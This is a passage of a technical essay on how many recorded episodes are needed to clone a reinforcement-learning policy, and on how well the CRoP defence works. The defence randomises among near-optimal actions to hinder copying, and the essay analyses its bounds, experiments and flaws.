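With probability at least 1 − δ, a clone that fits the recording perfectly disagrees with the target in at most this fraction of episodes. It also disagrees on at most this fraction of individual steps.

The classical argument continues from the error rate per step. An episode has H steps, so the chance of at least one error is at most H times that rate, and an error can cost at most the whole return R. Writing J for expected return, with T for the target and C for the copy, and leaving out constants and δ:

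$$J_T - J_C \lesssim \frac{R\,H \ln|\Pi|}{n}.$$

DAgger has a different bound because the target labels the states that the copy itself reaches. The copy's error rate in its own episodes then falls roughly as ln|Π|/n. To find what those errors cost, let the copy play the first k steps and the target play the rest. Handing the copy one more step lowers the expected return by exactly the Q-value its action loses there. Each wrong action loses at most μ, so over H steps

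$$J_T - J_C \lesssim \frac{\mu\,H \ln|\Pi|}{n}.$$

In the two-state task, μ is 1.66, the reward lost by leaving the food. If one error ends all further reward, μ is as large as R and DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's.

Suppose a task has 20 states, two actions and 500 steps worth up to 1 point each, so that H = R = 500. If the policy does not depend on the time step, there are 2²⁰ deterministic policies, about a million, and ln|Π| is 13.9. If a wrong action loses at most 5 points and the copier wants to come within 25 points of the target, the cloning bound is about 139,000 episodes and the DAgger bound is about 1,400.

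### Removing the horizon

The derivation above shows why the cloning figure is far too high. It already limits q, the fraction of *episodes* that contain an error. The copy and the target behave identically until they first disagree, so they disagree in the same fraction of the copy's own episodes. Each of those episodes loses at most R, so the gap is at most R × q. With a 5% chance of failure, the copier in the example needs about 340 episodes.

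The classical argument loses a factor of H because it combines two worst cases that no single clone can produce. Its bound on the error rate per step is tight for a clone that errs throughout a few episodes, while its bound on the damage is tight for a clone that errs once in each of many episodes.

This shortcut only works for a clone that fits its recording perfectly. Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for clones trained with the logarithmic loss, the usual −ln π(a|s), and show that it holds up better when the fit is imperfect. For a deterministic target, with probability at least 1 − δ,

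$$J_T - J_C \le \frac{8R \ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Even with all its constants included, this bound asks for only 2,800 episodes in the example.

The number of samples needed depends on the horizon again if the learner needs a separate policy for each time step. The learner then has 2²⁰ policies to choose from at each of the 500 steps, which makes ln|Π| 500 times as large. Most neural policies avoid this by using the same parameters at every step.

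Queries help less than the classical bounds suggest. Foster and colleagues construct tasks with rewards of up to 1 per step where every algorithm, with or without queries, leaves a gap of order H/n, even though Π contains only two policies and μ is 1. An owner who blocks queries but can't stop people watching therefore can't count on multiplying the number of samples a copier needs by H. Queries do help in another of their tasks, where a state that the target never visits would reveal which policy it follows. A copier who can explore and query goes to that state and identifies the policy within a few episodes, while one who only watches never sees the state.

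Foster and colleagues tested the effect of horizon by varying the episode length from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated figure walks by controlling its joints, and in the Atari game BeamRider. They rescaled the rewards to keep the target's return the same at every length. The copies had the target's network architecture, so Π contained the target. For a given number of recorded episodes, as episodes got longer, the gap hardly changed in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because longer episodes contain more examples.

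Longer episodes did make copying harder in two other tasks, completing sequences of brackets and steering a car around obstacles. In both tasks, the target's network also became more complex as episodes grew longer, which corresponds to a larger ln|Π| in the bound.

In Walker2d and BeamRider, the researchers made the target deterministic by having it always take its average or most likely action. Their results for these tasks therefore can't show how much harder a randomising target is to copy.

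### When the target randomises

A simple example is a task with one state and one step, in which action A earns 1 and action B earns 0. If the target always chooses A, a single observation is enough for a perfect copy. If the target chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin, a clone that sees 45 A's in 100 observations will choose A 45% of the time and earn 0.05 less than the target on average. The typical error after n observations is √(0.25/n), so making the copy ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many observations. The error is 0.05 after 100 observations and 0.005 after 10,000.

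Foster and colleagues generalise this using the variance that the target's own choices add to its return:

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\left[(V(s_h) - Q(s_h,a_h))^2\right].$$

Here V(s) is the target's expected return from state s before it draws its action, and Q(s,a) is the Q-value of the action it draws. In the coin example, σ² is 0.25. Leaving out constants, their bound for any target in Π is

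$$J_T - J_C \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \ln|\Pi|}{n}} + \frac{R \ln n \,\ln|\Pi|}{n}.$$

A deterministic target has σ² = 0, so only the second term remains, and reaching a gap of ε takes about R ln|Π|/ε episodes. For a randomising target, the first term requires about σ² ln|Π|/ε² episodes, and a better proof could not remove this term in general. For any σ² between H and H², Foster and colleagues construct tasks with only two candidate policies in which every algorithm, even one that can make queries, has at least a one-in-eight chance of missing the target's return by an amount of order √(σ²/n).

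This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect a copier to need more samples when the policy is randomised. The size of the increase depends on σ², which is small when the randomisation is gentle. The table gives the larger of the two requirements for the 500-step task with ln|Π| = 13.9, leaving out constants and the ln n factor.

| Target | Return given up | σ² | Episodes for a gap of 50 | Gap of 5 | Gap of 0.5 |
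| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic | 0 | 0 | 140 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| Gives up one point on a random tenth of steps | 50 | 45 | 140 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| Tosses a coin at the start between full return and nothing | 250 | 62,500 | 350 | 35,000 | 3,500,000 |

Copying the policy in the bottom row takes a hundred times as many episodes for each tenfold gain in accuracy, but no owner would deploy it. The policy in the middle row loses a tenth of its return, and by this estimate it is no harder to copy than the deterministic one.

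The 1/ε² requirement takes over only when the copier wants a gap below σ²/R, which is 0.09 points for the middle row. More generally, suppose the target gives up ρ points with probability p at each step. Then σ² is Hp(1 − p)ρ², and the owner's own loss is Hpρ. The slow rate begins to matter at a gap of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{R} = Hp\rho \times \frac{(1-p)\rho}{R}.$$

When a single action reduces the total return only slightly, the last factor is tiny. The owner would benefit only if the copier wanted a copy whose error was far smaller than the return the owner sacrificed. The lower bound doesn't help the owner either, because it requires σ² to be at least H, which is 500 in this example.

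An accuracy copier may also not need to estimate the probabilities. In the coin example, the copier can't tell which action is better, but it could if the target chose its best action nine times in ten.

A fidelity copier does have to estimate the probabilities, so gentle randomisation increases the number of samples it needs by much more. If the target takes its second action one time in ten, the copier must observe it about 900 times in a state before the typical error in that probability falls to 0.01. It needs to observe a deterministic target there only once. Rajaraman and colleagues show more generally that the distance between the copy's action probabilities and the target's shrinks only as √(|A|/n), where |A| is the number of actions, even in a task with a single state.

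Randomisation could also make the policy class larger. If the learner in the example had to allow for 101 possible probabilities in each state, from 0% to 100%, ln|Π| would rise from 13.9 to 92. A neural network that outputs action probabilities can already represent such policies, so the owner gains little unless the randomness follows a complicated pattern. Even then, a copier with queries may not have to learn the pattern. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the target draws its first move from a complicated distribution, but a simple second move can repair any mistake. DAgger learns the repair within a few episodes. A copier who only watches and must output a policy from Π has to learn the complicated distribution first.

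### Average copies and actual copies

Rajaraman and colleagues appear to contradict the slow rate. They study *tabular* tasks, where the learner keeps a separate entry for each of |S| states at each time step and nothing learned in one entry carries over to another.

With a deterministic target, the clone makes mistakes only in entries missing from the recording. A state that the target visits with probability p at a given step is missing from n episodes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That state therefore adds p(1 − p)ⁿ, or at most about 0.37/n, to the clone's expected error rate at that step. Summing over the states and allowing for compounding error gives a gap of order |S|H²/n. In the 20-state example, this means about 74,000 episodes, compared with 340 for a learner that uses one policy at every step. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this order for every tabular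 task, even with queries.

For randomising targets, Rajaraman and colleagues find a gap of order |S|H² ln n/n, which is almost the same rate as for deterministic targets and has no 1/√n term. The coin example shows why that term is missing. A recording with too few A's produces a copy worse than the target, one with too many produces a better copy, and the gap averaged over all recordings is exactly zero. Individual copies still differ from the target by about 0.05 after 100 observations. Rajaraman and colleagues prove their result for deterministic targets both on average and with high probability, but their result for randomising targets only on average. Foster and colleagues' lower bound rules out a high-probability version of the second result.

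A copier usually has one recording, so the slow rate applies. But a copier who can make several recordings and measure return in the environment could train a copy on each and keep the best. In the coin example, about half of the copies would beat the target.

Rajaraman and colleagues also consider a copier who knows the environment's transition probabilities, as someone with an accurate simulator might. Their algorithm copies the target's action in every recorded state, and in other states it chooses actions that make its state visits resemble the target's. This improves the bound by a factor of at least √H, about 22 for 500 steps, but they prove the improvement only for deterministic targets.

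### Continuous actions

All these bounds require that the copy can reproduce an action exactly, which is realistic for a choice between left and right but not for the force a motor applies. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that a learner can get within about 1/n of the correct force and still never match it exactly. If every inexact action counts as an error, its error rate stays at 100% however much data it has.

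They also construct tasks in which small errors grow exponentially with the number of steps, H. The targets are smooth and deterministic, and the systems are stable, so the effect of any single disturbance soon dies away. Suppose the copy is also smooth and any noise it adds is the same in every state. If the best achievable error on the target's own states is of order e, the worst-case error when the copy acts on its own is at least of order 1.05ᴴ × e, until it reaches a ceiling. 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If e falls as 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories, copying 200 steps as accurately as 100 takes about 130 times as many trajectories.

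The proof uses two possible systems, each with a target policy that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The recording doesn't contain enough information to tell which system produced it, and any smooth copy that imitates well will destabilise one of the two. The result covers every method that learns from the recording alone, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice.

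A less simple copy can avoid this problem. In a simulation of one of these tasks, Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors built up quickly under ordinary cloning. They built up less under a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, and less still when that policy committed to four or eight actions at a time. Applying no control eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system settles by itself.

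Access to the environment can remove the exponential growth. If the copier knows how the system responds, it can consider only copies that keep the system stable. *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (Tu, Robey and colleagues, 2021) analyses this approach. If disturbed trajectories return to the target's path exponentially fast, of order q/ε² trajectories are enough at any horizon H. Here q is the effective number of parameters and ε is the total difference between the copy's and target's actions over an episode. Slower recovery needs more data. In one family of systems the paper studies, the requirement rises to order qH³/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four.

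Walker2d also has continuous actions, yet Foster and colleagues saw no growth with horizon there. The exponential result therefore describes a possible outcome rather than the usual one.

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth when the target's trajectories are sufficiently spread out. Their theorem concerns deterministic targets, but random actions could also spread trajectories and show the copier how the target recovers. Tu and colleagues mention DART, a method that adds noise to demonstrations for this purpose. An owner who randomises might therefore make the policy easier to copy in continuous control.

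### Copying a chess engine

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured how well a network can copy Stockfish, a chess engine that searches through possible continuations before choosing a move. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million games on Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would take a single processor about 24 years to compute.

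A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates and played the move with the highest predicted value, without any search. Its Lichess blitz rating was 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against bots. Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per move was rated 2713 against bots, about 400 points higher than the copy.

The copier in this experiment had more information than an observer would. It had the estimates, which serve as Q-values, whereas an observer sees only the move Stockfish chooses. Ruoss and colleagues compared the two kinds of data using smaller networks and one million games. The network trained on Q-values solved 83.3% of chess puzzles, and the behavioural clone solved 65.7%. In matches, the clone was 492 rating points weaker, which corresponds to scoring about 6% against the other network. Each position provides about 30 Q-values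 but only one chosen move, so the clone had fewer training examples. When both networks were trained on the same number of examples, the difference fell to 252 points.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a full-size transformer by cloning alone, on 525 million positions labelled with Stockfish's chosen move. Its blitz rating was 1493, better than 51% of Lichess players. Some of the difference from Ruoss and colleagues' best model may come from using one-sixteenth as many examples per training update. The clone could also play illegal moves, though it rarely did.

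The theoretical bounds can't predict how much data such a copy needs. At 16 bits per parameter, ln|Π| for this network is about 3 billion. Even if each position counted as a complete trajectory, R ln|Π|/n would be more than five times the largest possible loss.

Agreement with the target's moves is no better a guide to the clone's strength. The clone chose the same move as a strong setting of Stockfish 17 in 56% of ordinary test positions. That setting matched the labels, which came from Stockfish 16, only a little more often, in 63 of 100 positions, partly because many positions have several good moves. Yet the clone was more than a thousand rating points weaker than the engine it had copied.

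## Constrained randomisation of policy

A random action helps the owner only if it harms the copier more than it harms the owner. Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP) chooses random actions only from those whose Q-values are close to the best, to limit the harm to the owner.

### The 2019 sketch

Behzadan and Hsu outlined constrained randomisation of policy (CRoP) at the end of their paper on copying attacks. They proposed that the policy choose at random only among actions that were guaranteed, or at least likely, to keep its total regret below a maximum tolerable amount, $\Omega_{max}$. Regret is the return a policy gives up by not taking the best action.

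Their algorithm makes a list of feasible actions at every step. It starts with the action a that has the highest Q-value, then adds any action a′ for which

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a') \ge \Omega_{max}.$$

If the list ends up with more than one action, the policy draws one of them at random.

The inequality points the wrong way, so the printed algorithm allows only those suboptimal actions whose Q-values are too far below the best. Suppose a robot can go up, right, left or down, with Q-values of 10.0, 9.6, 9.2 and 8.6, and $\Omega_{max}$ is 1. Going down loses 1.4 relative to going up, while going right or left loses less than 1. As printed, the algorithm adds "down" to the list and leaves out "right" and "left", so the robot takes its worst action half the time. This is almost certainly a misprint for ≤, because the surrounding text describes the opposite rule.

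Reversing the inequality leaves two other problems. The text defines $\Omega_{max}$ as a limit on total regret, but the algorithm applies it to each step separately. A policy can therefore lose 0.9 points at each of 500 steps, or 450 points in total, without breaking the limit of 1. The owner also can't choose how often the policy takes its best action. In the example, the corrected list contains "up", "right" and "left", so the robot goes up only a third of the time. It would go up even less often if there were more near-equal actions.

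Behzadan and Hsu left the choice of threshold to future work, noting that it would require a model of how the number of observations affects the accuracy of the copier's estimates. With such a model, an owner could look for a saddle point, where neither owner nor copier can do better by changing strategy alone.

### The 2021 rule

Piazza and Behzadan used two settings instead of one. The allowed loss ρ limits how bad a random action can be, and δ is the probability that the policy plays its preferred action π(s). The rest of the time, the policy draws uniformly from the candidate actions, the alternatives whose Q-values lie within ρ of the preferred action's. If C(s) is the set of candidates in state s and |C(s)| is how many there are, the defended policy f has action probabilities

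$$f(a|s) = \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ (1-\delta)/|C(s)| & \text{if } a \in C(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In a state with no candidates, the policy has to play its preferred action, so a higher δ means less randomness.

This is the Q-difference variant. Two others use the *advantage*, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which compares an action with the value of the state rather than with the best action. In their simplest form, the advantage variant accepts actions whose Q-value is at most ρ below V(s), and the positive-advantage variant accepts only actions whose Q-value is above V(s).

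The table applies all three to the robot's four actions, with δ = 0.7, ρ = 1 and a state value of 9.4. The last three columns give the probability of each action.

| Action | Q-value | Loss | Advantage | Q-difference variant | Advantage variant | Positive-advantage variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 10.0 | 0 | +0.6 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Right | 9.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
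| Left | 9.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Down | 8.6 | 1.4 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Expected loss | | | | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

The advantage variant lets the robot go down, at a loss of 1.4, even though ρ is 1. It measures the shortfall from 9.4 rather than from the value of the best action, which is 0.6 higher, so the true limit on the loss is 1.6. With the positive-advantage variant, the loss here is at most 0.6, whatever the value of ρ.

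The advantage variants differ usefully from the original only if the owner uses a V(s) below the value of the best action, such as the value of a policy that already acts partly at random. If the agent always takes its best action, V(s) is 10.0 in this example. The advantage variant is then identical to the Q-difference variant, and the positive-advantage variant has no candidates left.

### What the owner loses

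The owner's loss follows from the *performance difference lemma*, which gives the difference in return between two policies as a sum of single-step losses. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) credits this standard result to Kakade and Langford (2002) and uses it to bound how far a copy falls short of its target.

The proof hands over control one step at a time, as in the argument for DAgger's bound. Here the original policy π starts with all N steps of an episode, and the defended policy f takes them over one by one from the beginning. Each step costs the Q-value that f's action loses there. Write $a_k$ for the action that f draws at step k, and Q for the Q-value under π over the steps that remain. The total cost is then

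$$J_\pi - J_f = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_f\left[Q(s_k,\pi(s_k)) - Q(s_k,a_k)\right].$$

With the Q-difference variant, the term in brackets is zero when the policy plays its preferred action and at most ρ when it plays a candidate. Candidates come up with probability at most 1 − δ, so

$$J_\pi - J_f \le N(1-\delta)\rho.$$

For 500 steps with δ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, the owner loses at most 15 points. The bound already accounts for random actions leading the policy into unfamiliar states, because the sum is over the states the defended policy visits. With a discount factor γ, 1/(1 − γ) replaces the number of steps N.

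The two-state task from the beginning gives an exact check of the bound. Staying in A loses 0.77 and moving in B loses 1.66, so with ρ = 1 only A has a candidate. With δ = 0.9, when in A, the defended policy stays one time in ten. An episode that starts in A makes 1.32 discounted visits to A on average, each with an expected loss of 0.077. The total loss is 0.10, which matches the difference between the earlier returns of 8.78 and 8.68. The bound is 1.0, ten times as large, because it assumes a candidate that loses the full ρ at every step.

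In this example, CRoP adds no randomness in B, where the agent spends nearly all its time and where the wrong action would lose a lot of reward. An observer would therefore learn the action in B, the more important one, by seeing it once.

An owner who limits the total loss of return can choose different combinations of δ and ρ. For example, a limit of 15 points over 500 steps allows δ = 0.7 with ρ = 0.1, or δ = 0.97 with ρ = 1. A lower δ produces more random actions, but the smaller ρ restricts them to actions that make almost no difference. A higher δ permits a larger ρ, which allows actions that matter more, but the policy takes them so rarely that the preferred action stands out.

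### Averages, discounts and estimates

The bound limits the average loss, so it doesn't protect against rare disasters. Suppose each candidate action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100 points and otherwise loses nothing. Its expected loss is 0.1, which is allowed when ρ = 0.1. With δ = 0.7, a 500-step episode includes about 150 of these actions, and about 14% of episodes suffer at least one 100-point loss. The average loss is still 15 points, which is within the bound. That risk might be acceptable in a game but not with an expensive robot.

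Discounting can hide losses too. Many agents learn Q-values with γ = 0.99, while their owners judge them by undiscounted score. If the pole in CartPole falls after 400 steps instead of 500, the score drops by 100 points. Seen from the first step, the discounted return drops by only about 1.1:

$$\frac{0.99^{400} - 0.99^{500}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 1.1.$$

An owner who set ρ to 2, thinking of it as two points of score, would therefore accept an action that lowers the score by 100. Atari games have another mismatch, because researchers often clip training rewards to between −1 and 1. The aliens in Space Invaders are worth between 5 and 30 points and the mystery ship is worth 200, but after clipping each counts as 1.

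The most serious difficulty is that an owner rarely has exact Q-values. If each estimate can be wrong by up to η, two actions that seem to differ by ρ could really differ by ρ + 2η. The bound becomes

$$J_\pi - J_f \le N(1-\delta)(\rho + 2\eta).$$

With η = 0.5, the 15-point limit in the earlier example rises to 165. Estimates are also likely to be worst for the actions CRoP has to evaluate, because a well-trained agent seldom takes its second or third choice and so has little experience of the consequences. Agents trained with PPO or A2C have no Q-values, so the owner has to train a Q-function just for the defence.

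Choosing candidates by their estimated values makes the problem worse, because the bad actions that qualify are those with overestimated Q-values. Suppose a state has six actions, as in Space Invaders, and each of the five alternatives actually loses 2 points. Suppose also that the errors in the estimated losses are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. With an allowed loss of ρ = 0.5, each bad action has a 6.7% chance of qualifying, and at least one qualifies in 29% of such states. Each random action in those states loses four times the allowed amount. Requiring each candidate to qualify under two independently trained Q-functions would reduce the 29% to about 2%, provided that their errors were independent.

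An owner who has a simulator can avoid much of this uncertainty by running the defended policy and measuring its return. The owner can then use the theoretical bound as a starting point for choosing ρ and δ. This testing works less well for rare disasters, which might not occur in a short test.

### What the copier's budget comes to

Piazza and Behzadan also tried to estimate how many observations a copier would need, partly by counting possible trajectories. At each of T steps, the policy plays either its preferred action or a candidate, which gives $2^T$ patterns, or about $10^{60}$ for a 200-step episode. A copier that had to wait for an episode without any random actions would almost certainly never see one, since at δ = 0.7 the chance of one is $0.7^{200}$, or about one in $10^{31}$.

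But a copier doesn't need to wait for that, because a clone can learn the right action for one state from an episode that contains random actions in all the others. Suppose the task has 20 states. A single 200-step episode visits each of them ten times on average and shows the preferred action on about seven of those visits. The copier only has to identify 20 actions, however many ways the random ones could be arranged across an episode. A neural network does better still in tasks where states rarely repeat, because it pools observations from similar states. The exponential count would apply only to a copier who memorised whole episodes and couldn't generalise.

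The other part of the analysis gives a far smaller number. If the policy plays its preferred action with probability δ, an observer needs 1/δ visits to a state, on average, to see that action. At δ = 0.7, that is 1.43 visits instead of one. Raising the average to ten visits would require δ = 0.1, and the policy would then take an alternative action nine times out of ten in states that have one.

The 1/δ rule leaves out the extra evidence a copier needs to recognise the preferred action. The copier may see that action on the first visit, but can't tell that it is the preferred one without further evidence, such as which action appears most often. Piazza and Behzadan's formal lower bound doesn't correct this omission, because it is vacuous for short recordings, which are the ones an owner would most like to make useless.

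Foster and colleagues' bound gives a better idea of how many recordings a copier needs if they only want to match the target's return. Take a 500-step task with a maximum return of 500, where every step has a candidate that loses exactly 0.1 points. At δ = 0.7, the owner gives up 15 points. But by the bound, the randomness substantially increases the number of recordings needed only if the copier wants to come within about 0.002 points of the target's return.

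A copier who wants fidelity still has to estimate the action probabilities. At δ = 0.7, estimating them with a typical error of 0.01 takes 2,100 observations of the same state, far more than the 1/δ rule suggests. CRoP therefore works best against a copier who wants to reproduce exactly how often the target takes each action, and few motives for copying a policy require that.

### The experiments

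Piazza and Behzadan tested CRoP in CartPole and two Atari games, Breakout and Space Invaders, against a copier that used DQfD, as in Behzadan and Hsu's attack. They concluded that CRoP was an effective and practical defence against copying.

In the CartPole test with δ = 0.7, the target took something other than its preferred action on 1,345 of 2,000 steps, about two-thirds, and still kept the pole up for the full 200 steps of each of its ten episodes. At first sight, the policy seems to have a lot of room for randomness.

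However, the reported count of 1,345 is far too high for δ = 0.7. At that setting, the policy should depart from its preferred action on at most 30% of steps, or about 600 of 2,000, and chance would shift that number by only 20 or so either way. The count would fit much better if 0.7 had been the probability of taking a *candidate* action, which would give an expected count of 1,400, or slightly fewer if some states had no candidates. Other entries in the same table are also inconsistent, so it is hard to be sure which version of the defence produced which result.

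It makes a real difference which way round the probability was. CartPole has only two actions, and DQfD's imitation loss wants the recorded action's Q-value to be 0.8 above the other's. Write d for the copy's Q-value of the preferred action minus its Q-value of the alternative. If the recording shows the preferred action with probability p, the average imitation loss in that state is

$$p\,\max(0,\,0.8-d) + (1-p)\,\max(0,\,0.8+d).$$

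For p = 0.7, this is smallest at d = 0.8. The imitation loss therefore still pushes the copy to prefer the target's preferred action by the full margin, and with enough data the randomness has no effect on which action it ranks first. For p = 0.33, the smallest value is at d = −0.8, and the copy learns to prefer the alternative. So a copier who had never heard of CRoP would recover the original policy under one reading of δ and a different policy under the other. (DQfD's other losses use the recorded rewards and could shift the balance either way.)

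Full-length episodes are also a weak test of how much the defence harms performance. Any policy that keeps the pole up for 200 steps gets the maximum score, even if it is slightly clumsier than a perfect one. The pole might be swinging closer to its limit, which a longer episode could have revealed.

Some of the experiments used δ = 0, which means the policy never plays its preferred action in a state that has candidates. It still chooses at random when there are several candidates, but when there is only one, it plays that action every time. A CartPole state never has more than one candidate, so δ = 0 just replaces the original policy with another deterministic one. A clone can learn the new policy from one observation per state, as it could the original, and would then play the same second-choice actions as the owner.

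Atari games give CRoP a different kind of advantage, because some of their actions are interchangeable. In Breakout, pressing the fire button does nothing while the ball is in play, so a policy can switch between "fire" and "do nothing" without affecting the game. The same is true of firing in Space Invaders while the player's previous shot is still on the screen. These switches would reduce label agreement between target and copy, but a copier could remove them by treating actions with identical effects as the same action. The number of random actions is therefore a poor measure of how much protection an owner has gained.

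Ten test episodes are too few to detect moderate differences in games with variable scores. If the standard deviation of the scores is half their average, the average of ten episodes has a standard error of about 16%, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 22%. Each policy would need around 200 episodes for a 10% difference to be twice its standard error. Even then, the result would apply only to the two copies tested. Training the same algorithm twice on the same data can produce agents of quite different quality, so a fair comparison needs several copies trained on each kind of recording.

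A DQfD copier could also train from scratch, so the natural baseline for judging CRoP is the learning curve of an agent trained without any recording. If copies made from defended play learned more slowly than that agent, the copier would do better to discard the recording.

The experiment's biggest omission is a copier who knows about the defence. Piazza and Behzadan's copier treats every recorded action as the target's preferred action. A real copier who had read their paper and suspected CRoP could look for states where the target acts inconsistently, estimate δ from the action frequencies, and train a copy that discards the rarer actions. They could also use the recorded rewards to estimate Q-values and choose among the target's actions directly. None of this requires more access than the copier had in the experiment. A defence that works only while nobody expects it may be useful for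 a short time, but the published results don't show how long.

### After 2021

CRoP has had little visible influence on later work. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with more than a hundred references, describes the copying attacks of Behzadan and Hsu, Chen and colleagues, and Zhuang and colleagues, but doesn't cite the 2021 CRoP paper. The survey's five categories of defence are adversarial training, competitive training, robust learning, adversarial detection and defensive distillation. These mostly aim to keep an agent working when someone tampers with its inputs or training, rather than to keep its behaviour secret.

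The survey also says Behzadan and Hsu's attack repeatedly queries the target, but their copier only watched it. There doesn't seem to be an independent test of CRoP against such a copier.

*Embedding Information in Policy Randomness* (2026) hides messages in a stochastic policy's choices without reducing its performance, for example to identify the policy's owner or show which policy produced a recorded trajectory. The method has to preserve the policy's action probabilities for every message, not just on average over all possible messages. For example, a CRoP policy with δ = 0.5 could play its preferred action to send a 0 and a candidate to send a 1. Random messages would give the right balance, but an identification code made up mostly of 1s would make the policy play candidates most of the time.

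An owner who already uses CRoP could use its random draws to carry such a message. This would help prove where a recording came from, but like any watermark that leaves the action probabilities unchanged, it wouldn't expose a clone trained on the recording.

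## What random actions can and cannot prevent

When CRoP plays a candidate action, an observer records an action that the policy does not prefer. Piazza and Behzadan compare the effect on behavioural cloning to *label flipping*, in which someone changes some of the correct labels in a classifier's training data. They don't develop the comparison, but the theory of learning from flipped labels is well developed. Applying it to CRoP gives an estimate of how much harder CRoP makes copying, which the CRoP papers lack.

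### Counting votes in one state

Suppose a state has one candidate, so the policy plays its preferred action with probability δ > 1/2 and the candidate with probability 1 − δ. A copier can look at the n actions recorded in that state and take the more frequent one. This majority vote goes wrong only if the preferred action makes up half of the observations or less, although its expected share is δ.

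*Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, states it for errors in either direction. For errors in one direction, and observations between 0 and 1, the chance that the average falls short by ξ or more is at most $e^{-2n\xi^2}$. Here the shortfall has to be δ − 1/2, so

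$$P(\text{wrong vote}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{n(2\delta-1)^2}{2}\right).$$

The CRoP papers don't contain this calculation, which assumes only that the policy makes a fresh random draw at every visit, as CRoP does. Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives n ≈ 6/(2δ − 1)². The bound is conservative, and summing the binomial probabilities directly gives smaller values of n.

| δ | Observations by the bound | Observations by direct calculation |
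| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (deterministic) | 6 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 38 | about 15 |
| 0.6 | 150 | about 65 |

Copying every state correctly takes a little more data. In the earlier task with 20 states and 500 steps per episode, the bound requires 75 visits to each state at δ = 0.7 for a 95% chance that the copier makes no mistake in any state. If the policy visits the states equally often, three episodes provide enough visits.

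The owner gains more in states that the policy rarely visits. If the policy reaches a state once in 50 episodes, a copier of a deterministic policy waits about 50 episodes to learn the action there. At δ = 0.7, a copier who relies on the bound waits about 1,900 episodes. This serious delay only affects a copier who treats each state separately.

Additional candidates make the vote easier, because CRoP divides the remaining probability equally among them. With three candidates and δ = 0.7, each has a probability of 0.1. The same method then gives 23 observations instead of 38.

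### Pooling data across states

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) asked how many examples a learner needs to find a nearly correct rule if it picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Each example has one of two possible labels, and each label is flipped independently with probability η. In a two-action task where every state has a candidate, η is 1 − δ.

Take a rule that is wrong on a fraction d of examples. It disagrees with a recorded label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, or if the rule is right and the label is wrong. The disagreement rate is therefore

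$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta).$$

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees with a fraction η of the labels. As long as η is below one half, every other rule disagrees more often, so the noise doesn't change the ranking of the rules, but it brings their disagreement rates closer together. At δ = 0.7, a copy that is wrong on 5% of states disagrees with 32% of the recording, compared with 30% for a perfect copy of the preferred actions. In a clean recording, the rates would be 5% and 0%.

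Distinguishing two rates that are 1 − 2η times as far apart takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many observations, because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of their number. Angluin and Laird's theorem, as Diochnos restates it, asks for

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\Pi|}{\alpha}$$

examples. The learner then has a chance of at least 1 − α of finding a rule with an error below ε. A learner who doesn't know η can use an upper limit on it instead.

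For the 20-state task, which has about a million deterministic policies, this comes to nearly 88,000 examples at δ = 0.7 with ε and α both at 5%. With a clean recording, about 340 would be enough. Most of the difference comes from the ε² in the bound, which results from a fairly crude proof. Philip Laird later found a bound that grows with 1/ε, as the noise-free bound does. Under his bound, ignoring constants, randomisation multiplies the number of examples by 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 1.6 at δ = 0.9, 6.25 at 0.7 and 25 at 0.6.

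No copier can avoid that factor in general. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that the factor applies even to a learner that receives quantum examples. Such a learner could measure them to get ordinary examples, so a learner that starts with ordinary examples can't do better.

CRoP doesn't randomise in states without candidates, so its noise is uneven. Diochnos also covers this case by considering an adversary who is allowed to flip each label with probability η but can choose not to. Picking the rule with the fewest disagreements needs no more examples against this adversary than against one who flips every label they are allowed to. A CRoP owner with two actions is in the same position as the first adversary, because they may flip the action with probability 1 − δ at every step but do so only where there is a candidate.

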